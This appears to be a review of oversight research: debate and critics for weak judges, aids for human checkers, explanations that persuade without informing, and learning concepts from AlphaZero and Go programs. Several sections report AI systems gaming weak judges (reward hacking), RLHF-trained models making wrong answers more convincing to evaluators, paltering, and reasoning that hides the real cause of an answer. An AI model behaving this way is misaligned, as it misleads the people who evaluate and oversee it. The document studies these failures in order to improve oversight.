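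In 2024, Akbir Khan and others ran debates about stories that the judges could not read. Stronger debaters helped weaker judges reach the right answer. But when a single adviser argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, judges deferred more to stronger advisers and were less accurate as a result. The same year, Zachary Kenton and others used weak language models as judges on a wider range of tasks. When the judges had all the information, they did not consistently do better with debate than alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take such results to suggest that some of the earlier gains came from debaters finding evidence for the judge.

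Elasky and colleagues tested a gap in skill alone. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and an equally strong critic agreed or disagreed. A weaker model saw the problem and the arguments, then judged the answer. The table compares this setup with letting the proposer argue unopposed. Gains are in points of macro-F1, a score out of 100 that equally weights the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers.

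| Task | Stronger model (solved alone) | Judge (solved alone) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | none detected |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | none detected |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt |

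Debate helped the two pairs with the widest gaps, which doesn't fit well with the idea that help stops working as the gap widens. But both pairs worked on puzzles, so the type of task may explain why debate helped them.

Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. When gpt-oss-20B judged correctly, it had checked the answer for itself in 67–82% of cases without a critic and 16–31% with one. Neither condition held in the two pairs that gained nothing, so it isn't possible to tell from five pairs which condition matters more.

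Greater capability should make the first condition easier to meet, since stronger models tend to be better critics. The second condition depends on whether the judge can check the objection. A critic can provide an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through that one case. In the experiment, the critic's opening message provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. But if the only objection to a superhuman proof relies on another superhuman proof, a better critic may not help a human judge.

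### Training against a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues did not train the models to persuade the judge. Such training makes judging harder, because a system rewarded by a judge learns to exploit whatever the judge fails to catch. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics using rewards from a fixed, weaker judge. Without a critic, the judge became steadily less reliable, and the model's accuracy eventually fell even as its rewards rose. With a critic trained alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers rewarded the model for matching the known answers.

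The model learned to exploit an even weaker judge sooner, but another round of debate compensated. This is some of the most direct evidence that assistance can offset a wider gap. But the gap was modest, since the original judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The critic also needed a word limit. In early trials without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, even against correct solutions. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

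Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the gap between judge and model or the judge's own skill determines how badly training fools the judge. In one comparison, a judge with 3 billion parameters oversaw a model with 0.5 billion, and a judge with 7 billion oversaw a model with 1.5 billion. Training fooled the smaller judge 3.5 times sooner, although it had the bigger advantage over its model and should have lasted at least as long if the gap mattered most. Across 12 combinations, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were usually less badly fooled at the end. Even the 7-billion-parameter judge eventually accepted about half of the wrong answers.

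Wang cautions that 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the judge's skill from that of the gap. Only one of the judges was smaller than the model it checked, so the experiment provides little evidence about systems much stronger than their judges. Still, the result fits with prover-verifier games, which also suggest that a checker needs a minimum of competence. Human judges could become less reliable even if their skills stay the same, because stronger systems take on harder problems. A person who can spot most errors in school mathematics may spot very few in a research proof.

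### Help for human checkers

Most of the judges so far were models. Studies with human judges have tested critiques, conversations with an AI assistant, and splitting the work into smaller parts.

In 2022, William Saunders and others found that critiques written by models helped people notice flaws in summaries. According to Elasky and colleagues, they also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced answers that were harder to criticise. In 2024, Nat McAleese and others built CriticGPT to find errors in code. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. Model critics can also invent errors, which take time to read even when the person eventually rejects them.

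*Sandwiching* experiments test whether an oversight method works before anyone needs it for superhuman systems. They use a task that experts can do and non-experts can't, with a model whose ability lies between the two. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes success as how close non-experts using the method come to experts' results. In an early sandwiching experiment in 2022, Samuel Bowman and others found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it.

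In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Bowman's data and offered a less encouraging explanation for some of the gain. People could simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't. On questions of factual knowledge, those who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly.

That benefit shrinks as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20 of 100 questions. If a model gets 60 right and the person knows 10 of the answers it missed, the pair can get 70. If a better model gets 90 right and the person knows only 2 of the answers it missed, the pair can get 92. The gain falls from 10 questions to 2, and the person has no way to find the other 8 errors.

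In their own two experiments, Recchia and colleagues told participants that the model was right most of the time but not always. Neither form of assistance they tested gave an overall advantage, though reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong. In the second experiment, people searched the internet to check the model's answers and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

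*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with fact-checking. The AI system was right about 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, while individual people averaged 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and giving them search results and quotations from the AI raised it to 91.3%.

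When people saw the AI's verdict and confidence as well as the evidence, they relied on the AI too much. Evidence alone helped them when the AI was right without harming them when it was wrong. But as people got better at the task with practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

### Splitting the work into smaller judgements

Jain and colleagues' assistant used decomposition, dividing each sentence into separate factual claims and looking for evidence on each. Recursive summarisation applies the same idea to long texts. In 2021, OpenAI researchers had a model summarise short passages of a book, then summarise those summaries until one remained, so that people could judge each step without reading the whole book. But a detail that looks trivial in chapter two may matter in chapter thirty, and a person judging only the summary of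 chapter two won't know to object if the model leaves it out.

*FormalJudge* (2026) describes a method in which a judge model extracts simple facts from the record of another AI system's actions, and logic software determines whether those facts add up to deception. The method stayed above 90% accuracy across all sizes of overseen system tested, including when a 7-billion-parameter judge checked a 72-billion-parameter system, while ordinary model judges became less accurate as the overseen systems grew. The method relies on deception leaving facts that a small model can recognise. Because the person receives only a verdict, it makes the system's work checkable but not legible.

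Another approach divides the judgement among specialists. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can say that it isn't a heart condition. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such partial answers to estimate an AI system's accuracy on questions that no one expert can answer. Suppose each question has five options, and specialists rule out one of the four wrong ones at random. If the system's answer is the ruled-out option 5% of the time, it is wrong about 20% of the time. This method estimates how often the system fails but leaves many individual errors undetected.

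### Whether help can keep up

These results give some support to both the rising-cost view and the keeping-pace view. Which one is right depends on how fast the *effective gap* widens, meaning the gap between the system and a judge with help.

Suppose a system and an unaided judge start with equal Elo ratings, and the system gains 100 points with each generation. After five generations, the judge wins about 5% of the time. If assistance adds 80 points to the judge's rating each generation, the judge instead wins 36% of the time at that point, but still falls another 20 points behind with each generation. The judge keeps winning half the time only if assistance also adds 100 points per generation.

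No experiment has measured both rates over a wide range of ability. There is good evidence that judges who mostly defer to a model benefit less from their own knowledge as the model improves, and some evidence that critics can compensate for a weaker judge. The successful critics gave the judge something small enough to check, such as a failing input or a quotation. The keeping-pace view is therefore more plausible for programs and sourced factual claims than for a research plan whose flaws can be found only through an expert's overall judgement.

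### Models in place of human judges

Models are convenient judges because researchers can run thousands of trials, use questions with known answers, and choose judges at many levels of ability, none of which is easy with people. Such experiments can show that a method fails for a particular kind of weak judge or that it can work in principle, but not that people would respond the same way.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and AI judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about unfamiliar science and technology. After reading a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser produced no improvement. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other models did not change significantly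 when researchers had not given them a belief about the topic.

Some of this difference may arise because many models could already answer correctly and had less room to improve, while the researchers had balanced the human group so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. When the researchers instructed models to hold false beliefs, debate corrected some models but made others less accurate. A model that keeps defending such a belief may be following its instructions, rather than being unwilling to admit a mistake as a person might be.

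A human judge may lack the blind spots that two models can share, but may get tired or hesitate to contradict an expert. Experiments with model judges also can't measure how long a person would need to reach the same verdict, because a model reads a debate in seconds.

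## Experiments on explanations that persuade without informing

An explanation can help a reader finish quickly and feel that they understand the work, yet leave them to miss more errors, which nobody sees at the time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reader reviews 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and that each wrong answer they accept does $1,000 of damage. Without explanations, the reader spends ten minutes on each answer and accepts 8 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the reader spends four minutes on each and accepts 12. At $100 an hour, the explanations save $1,000 of reading time but cause another $4,000 of damage. A manager who recorded only the hours would conclude that the work had become more legible.

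Experiments can detect explanations that persuade without informing by measuring how often readers accept correct AI answers and how often they accept wrong ones. An informative explanation widens the difference between the two rates, while a merely persuasive one raises both. Researchers call the acceptance of wrong AI answers *overreliance*.

### Longer explanations and higher confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed 301 participants exam or trivia questions with a language model's explanations and asked how likely the model's answers were to be correct. The researchers calculated the chance that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6.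 The models' own probabilities for their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

A second experiment compared long explanations (roughly 64–115 words), short ones (24–34 words), and statements of only how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling which were correct. They scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons.

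Steyvers and colleagues simulated a system that writes "I am not sure" when its internal confidence is low, by keeping only people's responses to explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence. People then judged the model's reliability better, but their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, because they lacked the knowledge to correct the answers they doubted.

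Explanations may raise trust partly by making people feel that they understand. In a follow-up with 63 people, *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that AI-written explanations of charts about AI predictions raised both felt understanding and trust. In the paper's statistical model, about 85% of the gain in trust came through felt understanding. The ratings do not show whether anyone understood the charts better. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and others in which people who had worked with a confident AI remained more confident in their own judgements after they stopped using it.

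### Judging answers to problems that readers cannot solve

For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited 125 high-school graduates because they could follow an explanation but would struggle to verify the answer. Each participant received eight problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. An AI model, DeepSeek R1, had answered half the problems correctly. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged as right or wrong, and saw one of five kinds of accompanying material.

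| Material shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments were "persuasive but not informative", but their results support a milder conclusion. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers, but raised acceptance of correct ones more. The full reasoning raised acceptance of correct answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Arguments for and against produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, but each group made only about 200 judgements, half of them on wrong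 answers. A difference of seven points between groups that small could easily be due to chance.

Readers' ratings of the explanations give the strongest sign of false understanding. When people rated the full reasoning as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they rated it as unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Feeling that they had followed the reasoning was therefore a poor guide to whether the answer was right. Arguments for and against were an exception, since people judged better when they found them helpful.

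Other experiments found less benefit from explanations. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only an AI's predictions followed the accurate ones more often than the inaccurate ones. Persuasive explanations made people follow the AI more, but their reliance on inaccurate predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on accurate ones, and their average accuracy did not improve meaningfully. They also took longer to decide with the explanations.

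Persuasive explanations can also lead people to reject good work. According to the iStart trade-press report *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, people evaluating ideas were especially likely to follow an AI's advice to reject an idea when the AI gave a narrative explanation, even though some of that advice was wrong.

### What training for approval does to wrong answers

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to get high predicted ratings. It can raise them by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing.

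Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested which of these happens by having people evaluate small models before and after such training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky provers, which were told to mislead the verifier, these models had no instruction to mislead anyone.

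| Task and source of the training score | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the models' accuracy barely changed. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazier. But the trained model's code was harder to read, so they relied on those tests, and its wrong programs often passed all of them. In one case, evaluators could easily find the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but they judged the trained model's program correct even though it passed only 26.8%.

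Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that serious bugs may explain much of this. In the reading task, the training software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The model that assigned the scores never saw the passage. The model being trained could therefore do little except guess and sound convincing.

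Chandna and colleagues reran the version with general preferences, using full passages, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, the model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as its score rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two versions. In the programming version, about a third of the task descriptions were cut short, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

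So the increases of 18 to 24 points are probably higher than ordinary training would produce. But the bugs suggest that approval training becomes dangerous when neither the model nor its judge can tell what is right. For work beyond the best experts, the judge may be unable to tell even if the model can. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained directly on correctness misled people far less when wrong.

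*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence that approval and honesty can diverge. RLHF increased the share of answers given the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

### Explanations that leave out the real reason

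Researchers often test whether an explanation is faithful by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the hint changes the model's answer, a faithful explanation should include it. Suppose a hint changes 40 answers but appears in 10 of the explanations for them. The disclosure rate is then 25%, and the other 30 explanations would look like independent reasoning to a reader.

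In 2025, Yanda Chen and others used this method to show that models trained to reason at length don't always disclose the hints they use. The method can miss other kinds of unfaithfulness, because researchers look only for influences they planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions without planting anything. For example, a model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, then answer yes when asked whether the second is longer than the first, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that something other than the arguments determined the answers.

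Readers have trouble spotting unfaithful explanations. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work by Manasi Sharma and others, in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted answers with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. In their own experiment, Palod and colleagues asked readers whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. One-sided arguments did best, with 83% of responses rating them helpful, compared with 56.5% for DeepSeek R1's full reasoning. But a different model had written those arguments afterwards, so they could not have recorded how R1 reached its answers.

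Missing steps are also easy to overlook. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in flawed reasoning depended mostly on whether they agreed with the conclusion. Removing a necessary step barely changed their trust, apparently because they assumed it was too obvious to include. This is a problem for anyone who shortens work to make it more legible, because a good summary can leave out the same step as a defective argument.

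### Illusions of understanding

People overestimate their understanding even without AI. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Their participants thought they knew how everyday objects such as zips worked, but became much less confident when they had to explain them in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that Michael Chromik and others later found a similar illusion with AI. After reading explanations of an AI system's decisions, people felt they understood the system but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

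Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, argue that AI could spread such illusions through whole fields of science. They describe three kinds:

- *Explanatory depth:* researchers mistake the AI's knowledge for their own understanding.
- *Exploratory breadth:* researchers believe they are considering every testable idea when they are considering only those that AI tools can test. Huxley's *AI traps and illusions scientists urge not to trust artificial intelligence* gives the example of using AI to stand in for human behaviour, which leads researchers to neglect behaviour that AI can't model.
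- *Objectivity:* researchers treat AI as having no particular viewpoint, or as representing every viewpoint, and overlook the assumptions built into it.

The danger for science is a "monoculture", in which a few methods and viewpoints crowd out the rest. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain error 40% of the time. All three will miss it 6.4% of the time if they judge independently, but 40% of the time if they all rely on the same AI explanation and share its blind spot. Science could then "produce more but understand less", in Messeri and Crockett's words, even as every reviewer reports that the work is clear.

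Their article is an argument and does not measure how often these illusions occur or how much damage they do. It also needs a comparison with science before AI, when scientists already misunderstood their own methods and followed intellectual fashions. But the work by Rozenblit, Keil and Chromik suggests a practical test of understanding, which is to ask readers to explain the result or predict a new case. This test takes time, so estimates of reading time should include it.

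### When checking is easier than trusting

Explanations do reduce overreliance in some conditions. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. A simple version of this idea is that checking is worthwhile when

p × q × D > c

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, q is the chance that checking would reveal the error, D is the damage it would do and c is the cost of checking. An explanation that takes as much effort to check as the original task barely lowers c, so people may sensibly ignore it.

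The researchers tested their account with mazes. Participants had to pick the right exit from four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was correct 80% of the time. Some also saw its proposed path highlighted. In the first of five experiments, which had 340 participants, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes but made no detectable difference in small or medium ones. Following a highlighted path through a large maze is much easier than finding one. In further experiments, overreliance fell more when explanations were easier to check, and it also fell when people earned more for correct answers.

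When the AI was wrong, the path it gave as an explanation always went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the error. A language model's wrong argument may have no such visible mistake, especially if training has rewarded the model for sounding convincing.

Later work also supports explanations that give people something to check. According to Palod and colleagues, a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and others found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones. Similarly, Jain and colleagues found that search results and quotations helped fact-checkers more than an AI's verdict did. Forcing people to think before they see an explanation is less reliable. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this made people accept fewer wrong predictions but also fewer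 correct ones.

Paying people for accuracy may not be enough to stop them from accepting wrong AI answers when checking is hard. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), in which researchers deliberately used a model that was usually wrong. Without AI, people answered 27% of the questions correctly and said they didn't know 44% of the time. With AI, those figures fell to 9% and 3%, and paying for accuracy raised them to only 16% and 8%. The loss of accuracy is larger than it would be with a good adviser, but the result shows how readily people replace "I don't know" with a wrong answer.

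### Does the danger grow with capability?

Stronger AI systems could make people more likely to think they understand something when they don't, either by becoming more persuasive or by giving less faithful explanations, and evidence that they do one is not evidence that they do the other.

There is reasonable evidence that AI has become very persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found it more persuasive than champion debaters, and in Khan's experiments judges deferred more to stronger advisers. But Engels and colleagues found that more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges when an opponent could reply. Wen and colleagues compared the same models before and after training, so their results reflect what the training rewarded and are little evidence about the effects of greater capability. Deception may itself make an explanation more persuasive. *Deceptive explanations by large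 language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 589 people in which deceptive explanations of news headlines were more persuasive than honest ones.

Some of the evidence on faithfulness points the other way. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than models without that training, though the comparison used only one kind of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* also found that such models were generally more faithful. Neither result establishes a trend across model generations, and a model that appears faithful can still be hard to monitor if it omits important factors.

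Persuasive explanations also mislead readers less often when the system is more accurate. Suppose readers always accept 75% of correct answers and 54% of wrong ones, as they did with DeepSeek R1's full reasoning. If a system is right half the time, 27 of every 100 answers are wrong and accepted. If it is right 90% of the time, only about 5 are. The damage per error would have to grow fivefold to cancel that improvement. But rarer errors also make checking less worthwhile, because p falls in the formula above. If readers stopped checking, they would accept all 10 wrong answers, which is still far fewer than 27 but nearly twice as many as when they checked.

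No experiment has given comparable readers the same difficult problems with explanations from several generations of models, and measured both how often the readers accept wrong answers and how faithful the explanations are. Such an experiment should include experts with hours to spend. Wen and colleagues allowed at most ten minutes per judgement, and most of Palod and colleagues' participants could not solve the problems they were given, so neither experiment measured which errors a determined specialist would catch.

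## Experiments on finding a model's concepts and teaching them to people

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, investigated whether the chess program AlphaZero uses concepts that people lack, and whether the best players could learn them. They worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, whereas most readers in the experiments on persuasive explanations had little time or little expertise.

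AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can nonetheless be predicted from the activity inside its network. This fits the natural abstraction hypothesis for at least part of what AlphaZero learned. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts it had learned that humans don't have.

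### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

Before choosing a move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations of the game. At each step, every layer of its network produces a list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

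To find v, they compare the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones that it rejected. They look for the simplest v for which

v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t) at every step t

where z⁺(t) is the list of activations at step t of the preferred continuation and z⁻(t) is the list for a rejected one. The simplest v is the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which pushes most of them to zero. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 1) on the rejected one. The second number is the same on both lines, so v would ignore it. If a plan works by avoiding something, the inequality runs the other way.

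This method can miss concepts that AlphaZero represents in a more complicated way. To improve their chances of finding advanced ones, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the candidates in two stages:

- *Teachability.* They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help this student more than random positions from AlphaZero's games do. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
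- *Novelty.* They tried to reconstruct each remaining v from patterns of activation in AlphaZero's own games, and again from patterns in games between human grandmasters. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the better reconstruction. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Out of 10,000 candidates, about 175 would survive both stages, so the grandmasters received concepts that the researchers had selected for being easy to teach, at least to another network. The survival rate of under 2% is not an estimate of the share of AlphaZero's concepts that people could learn, because many of the rejected candidates were probably already familiar or useful in only one position.

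### What four grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster first tried 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
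|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All four** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses totaling a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error.

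A bigger weakness is that no comparison group practised on other hard puzzles, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players who look for such moves routinely, but they present the result only as a proof of concept.

One puzzle shows the kind of idea the players had to learn. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn one square, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king enough for White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and stand better, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose.

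Players already knew every part of this plan, but they were surprised by the combination, which breaks the usual rules about protecting valuable pieces. These concepts were close enough to human ones for an expert to learn some of them from a few examples, even though AlphaZero is far beyond human level, where Olah's curve predicts alien concepts. More alien concepts may exist among the candidates that the filters removed, or among those the method could not find.

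The lessons contained no words. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind this puzzle, but they warn that their description may be incomplete. A grandmaster could therefore learn to apply a concept that nobody could fully state. That is a form of understanding, but it would be hard to pass on in a written report, and it does not show that the grandmaster could tell when AlphaZero was wrong. To test legibility, researchers would have to mix AlphaZero's real plans with subtly flawed ones and ask the players to tell them apart.

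The experiment also doesn't show whether teaching gets harder as the teacher gets stronger, because the grandmasters learned from only one system and had a fixed amount of time. In the formula N × c for the effort of learning unfamiliar concepts, the experiment shows that c is low enough for some exceptional students to learn some concepts. Repeating it with several versions of AlphaZero, and recording how long the players needed, would show how c changes as the teacher gets stronger.

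### How professional Go changed

Go players have learned from superhuman programs on a much larger scale, though not in a controlled experiment. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs soon followed. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one of them, KataGo, to grade more than 5.8 million professional moves played between 1950 and 2021. Each move's score was 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it lost compared with KataGo's choice.

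The quality of play changed little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. After adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, moves that started a new sequence were about 0.61 points worse than other moves before the programs appeared, and about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

Memorising the programs' moves may explain some of the players' improvement, but it cannot easily explain all of it. Shin and colleagues looked at decisions where memory would not help. Decision quality still rose when they left out every move that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. It also rose for moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game is in a position that neither player has seen before, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's recommendations.

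*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020), an earlier analysis, suggests that Go players needed to see more than an AI's moves to learn from it. AlphaGo's published games showed only its moves. From October 2017, players could use open-source programs that also displayed the winning chance of each option and how the program expected play to continue. The study examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals and found meaningful improvement only after these programs arrived. The explanations may have helped, but the programs also let players practice by analyzing their own positions as often as they liked, so the timing cannot separate the effect of explanation from that of practice.

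Access to the programs seems to help players improve. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which Korean army Go players who could not use the new software did not improve significantly, while their peers did. It also cites work by Choi and others in which the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

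Superhuman Go programs changed people's opening strategy less than many players expected. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. The mix of first and second moves shifted sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon returned to its earlier level, and no new family of openings appeared. Programs trained without human games largely arrived at openings that people already used. Beheim suggests that AlphaGo's style would have seemed totally alien to a player in feudal Japan, but not to one in 2016. But the first two moves are a coarse measure, and much of what makes a program superhuman may happen later in the game.

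Players learned from the machines but did not catch up. According to Beheim, no human has an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. People can therefore learn a lot from a superhuman system without closing most of the gap.

Both games also suit learners unusually well. The rules are fixed, the goal is clear, and a program can grade any move, so players can find out within seconds whether they have understood. Someone trying to learn from an AI system's economic forecast or research plan may have to wait years for such feedback.

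### New words for machine concepts

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) argues that learning from superhuman models is becoming easier because they can now explain their actions in English. These explanations help only if English has suitable words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* argues that English often lacks them, and that superhuman systems will probably make the shortage worse. A long description could in principle replace a new word, but people would struggle to discuss houses if they had to define "house" each time.

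The paper's method adds one word to a language model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. The researchers train only the new word's embedding, using pairs of answers in which one fits the intended concept and the other does not. Because the rest of the model doesn't change, it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

Two of the three experiments taught a human concept to Gemma, a language model from Google. With a new word for obeying length limits, Gemma gave many more answers of the requested length. Another new word, for variety, greatly raised its chance of guessing a secret number from 1 to 9 within 100 guesses. Without the word, Gemma kept guessing 5 or 7, so that chance was only about 20%.

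The third experiment aimed to convey a concept from the model to people. The researchers trained a word on answers that Gemma had rated highly. Gemma gave an effusive recipe when they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, and refused on safety grounds when they asked for the opposite. A person can learn from this that Gemma rates refusals poorly. The word's effect was modest, though, with average ratings of 3.8 out of 5 for "good" answers and 3.2 for "not good" ones.

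In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked a small version of Gemma to explain its new words. They tested each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and checking whether the answers changed in the same way. Across seven simple concepts, such as short answers and flattery, the new words reproduced on average 92% of the difference between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. Gemma's longer explanations reproduced 83%, and the first synonym it gave reproduced 25%.

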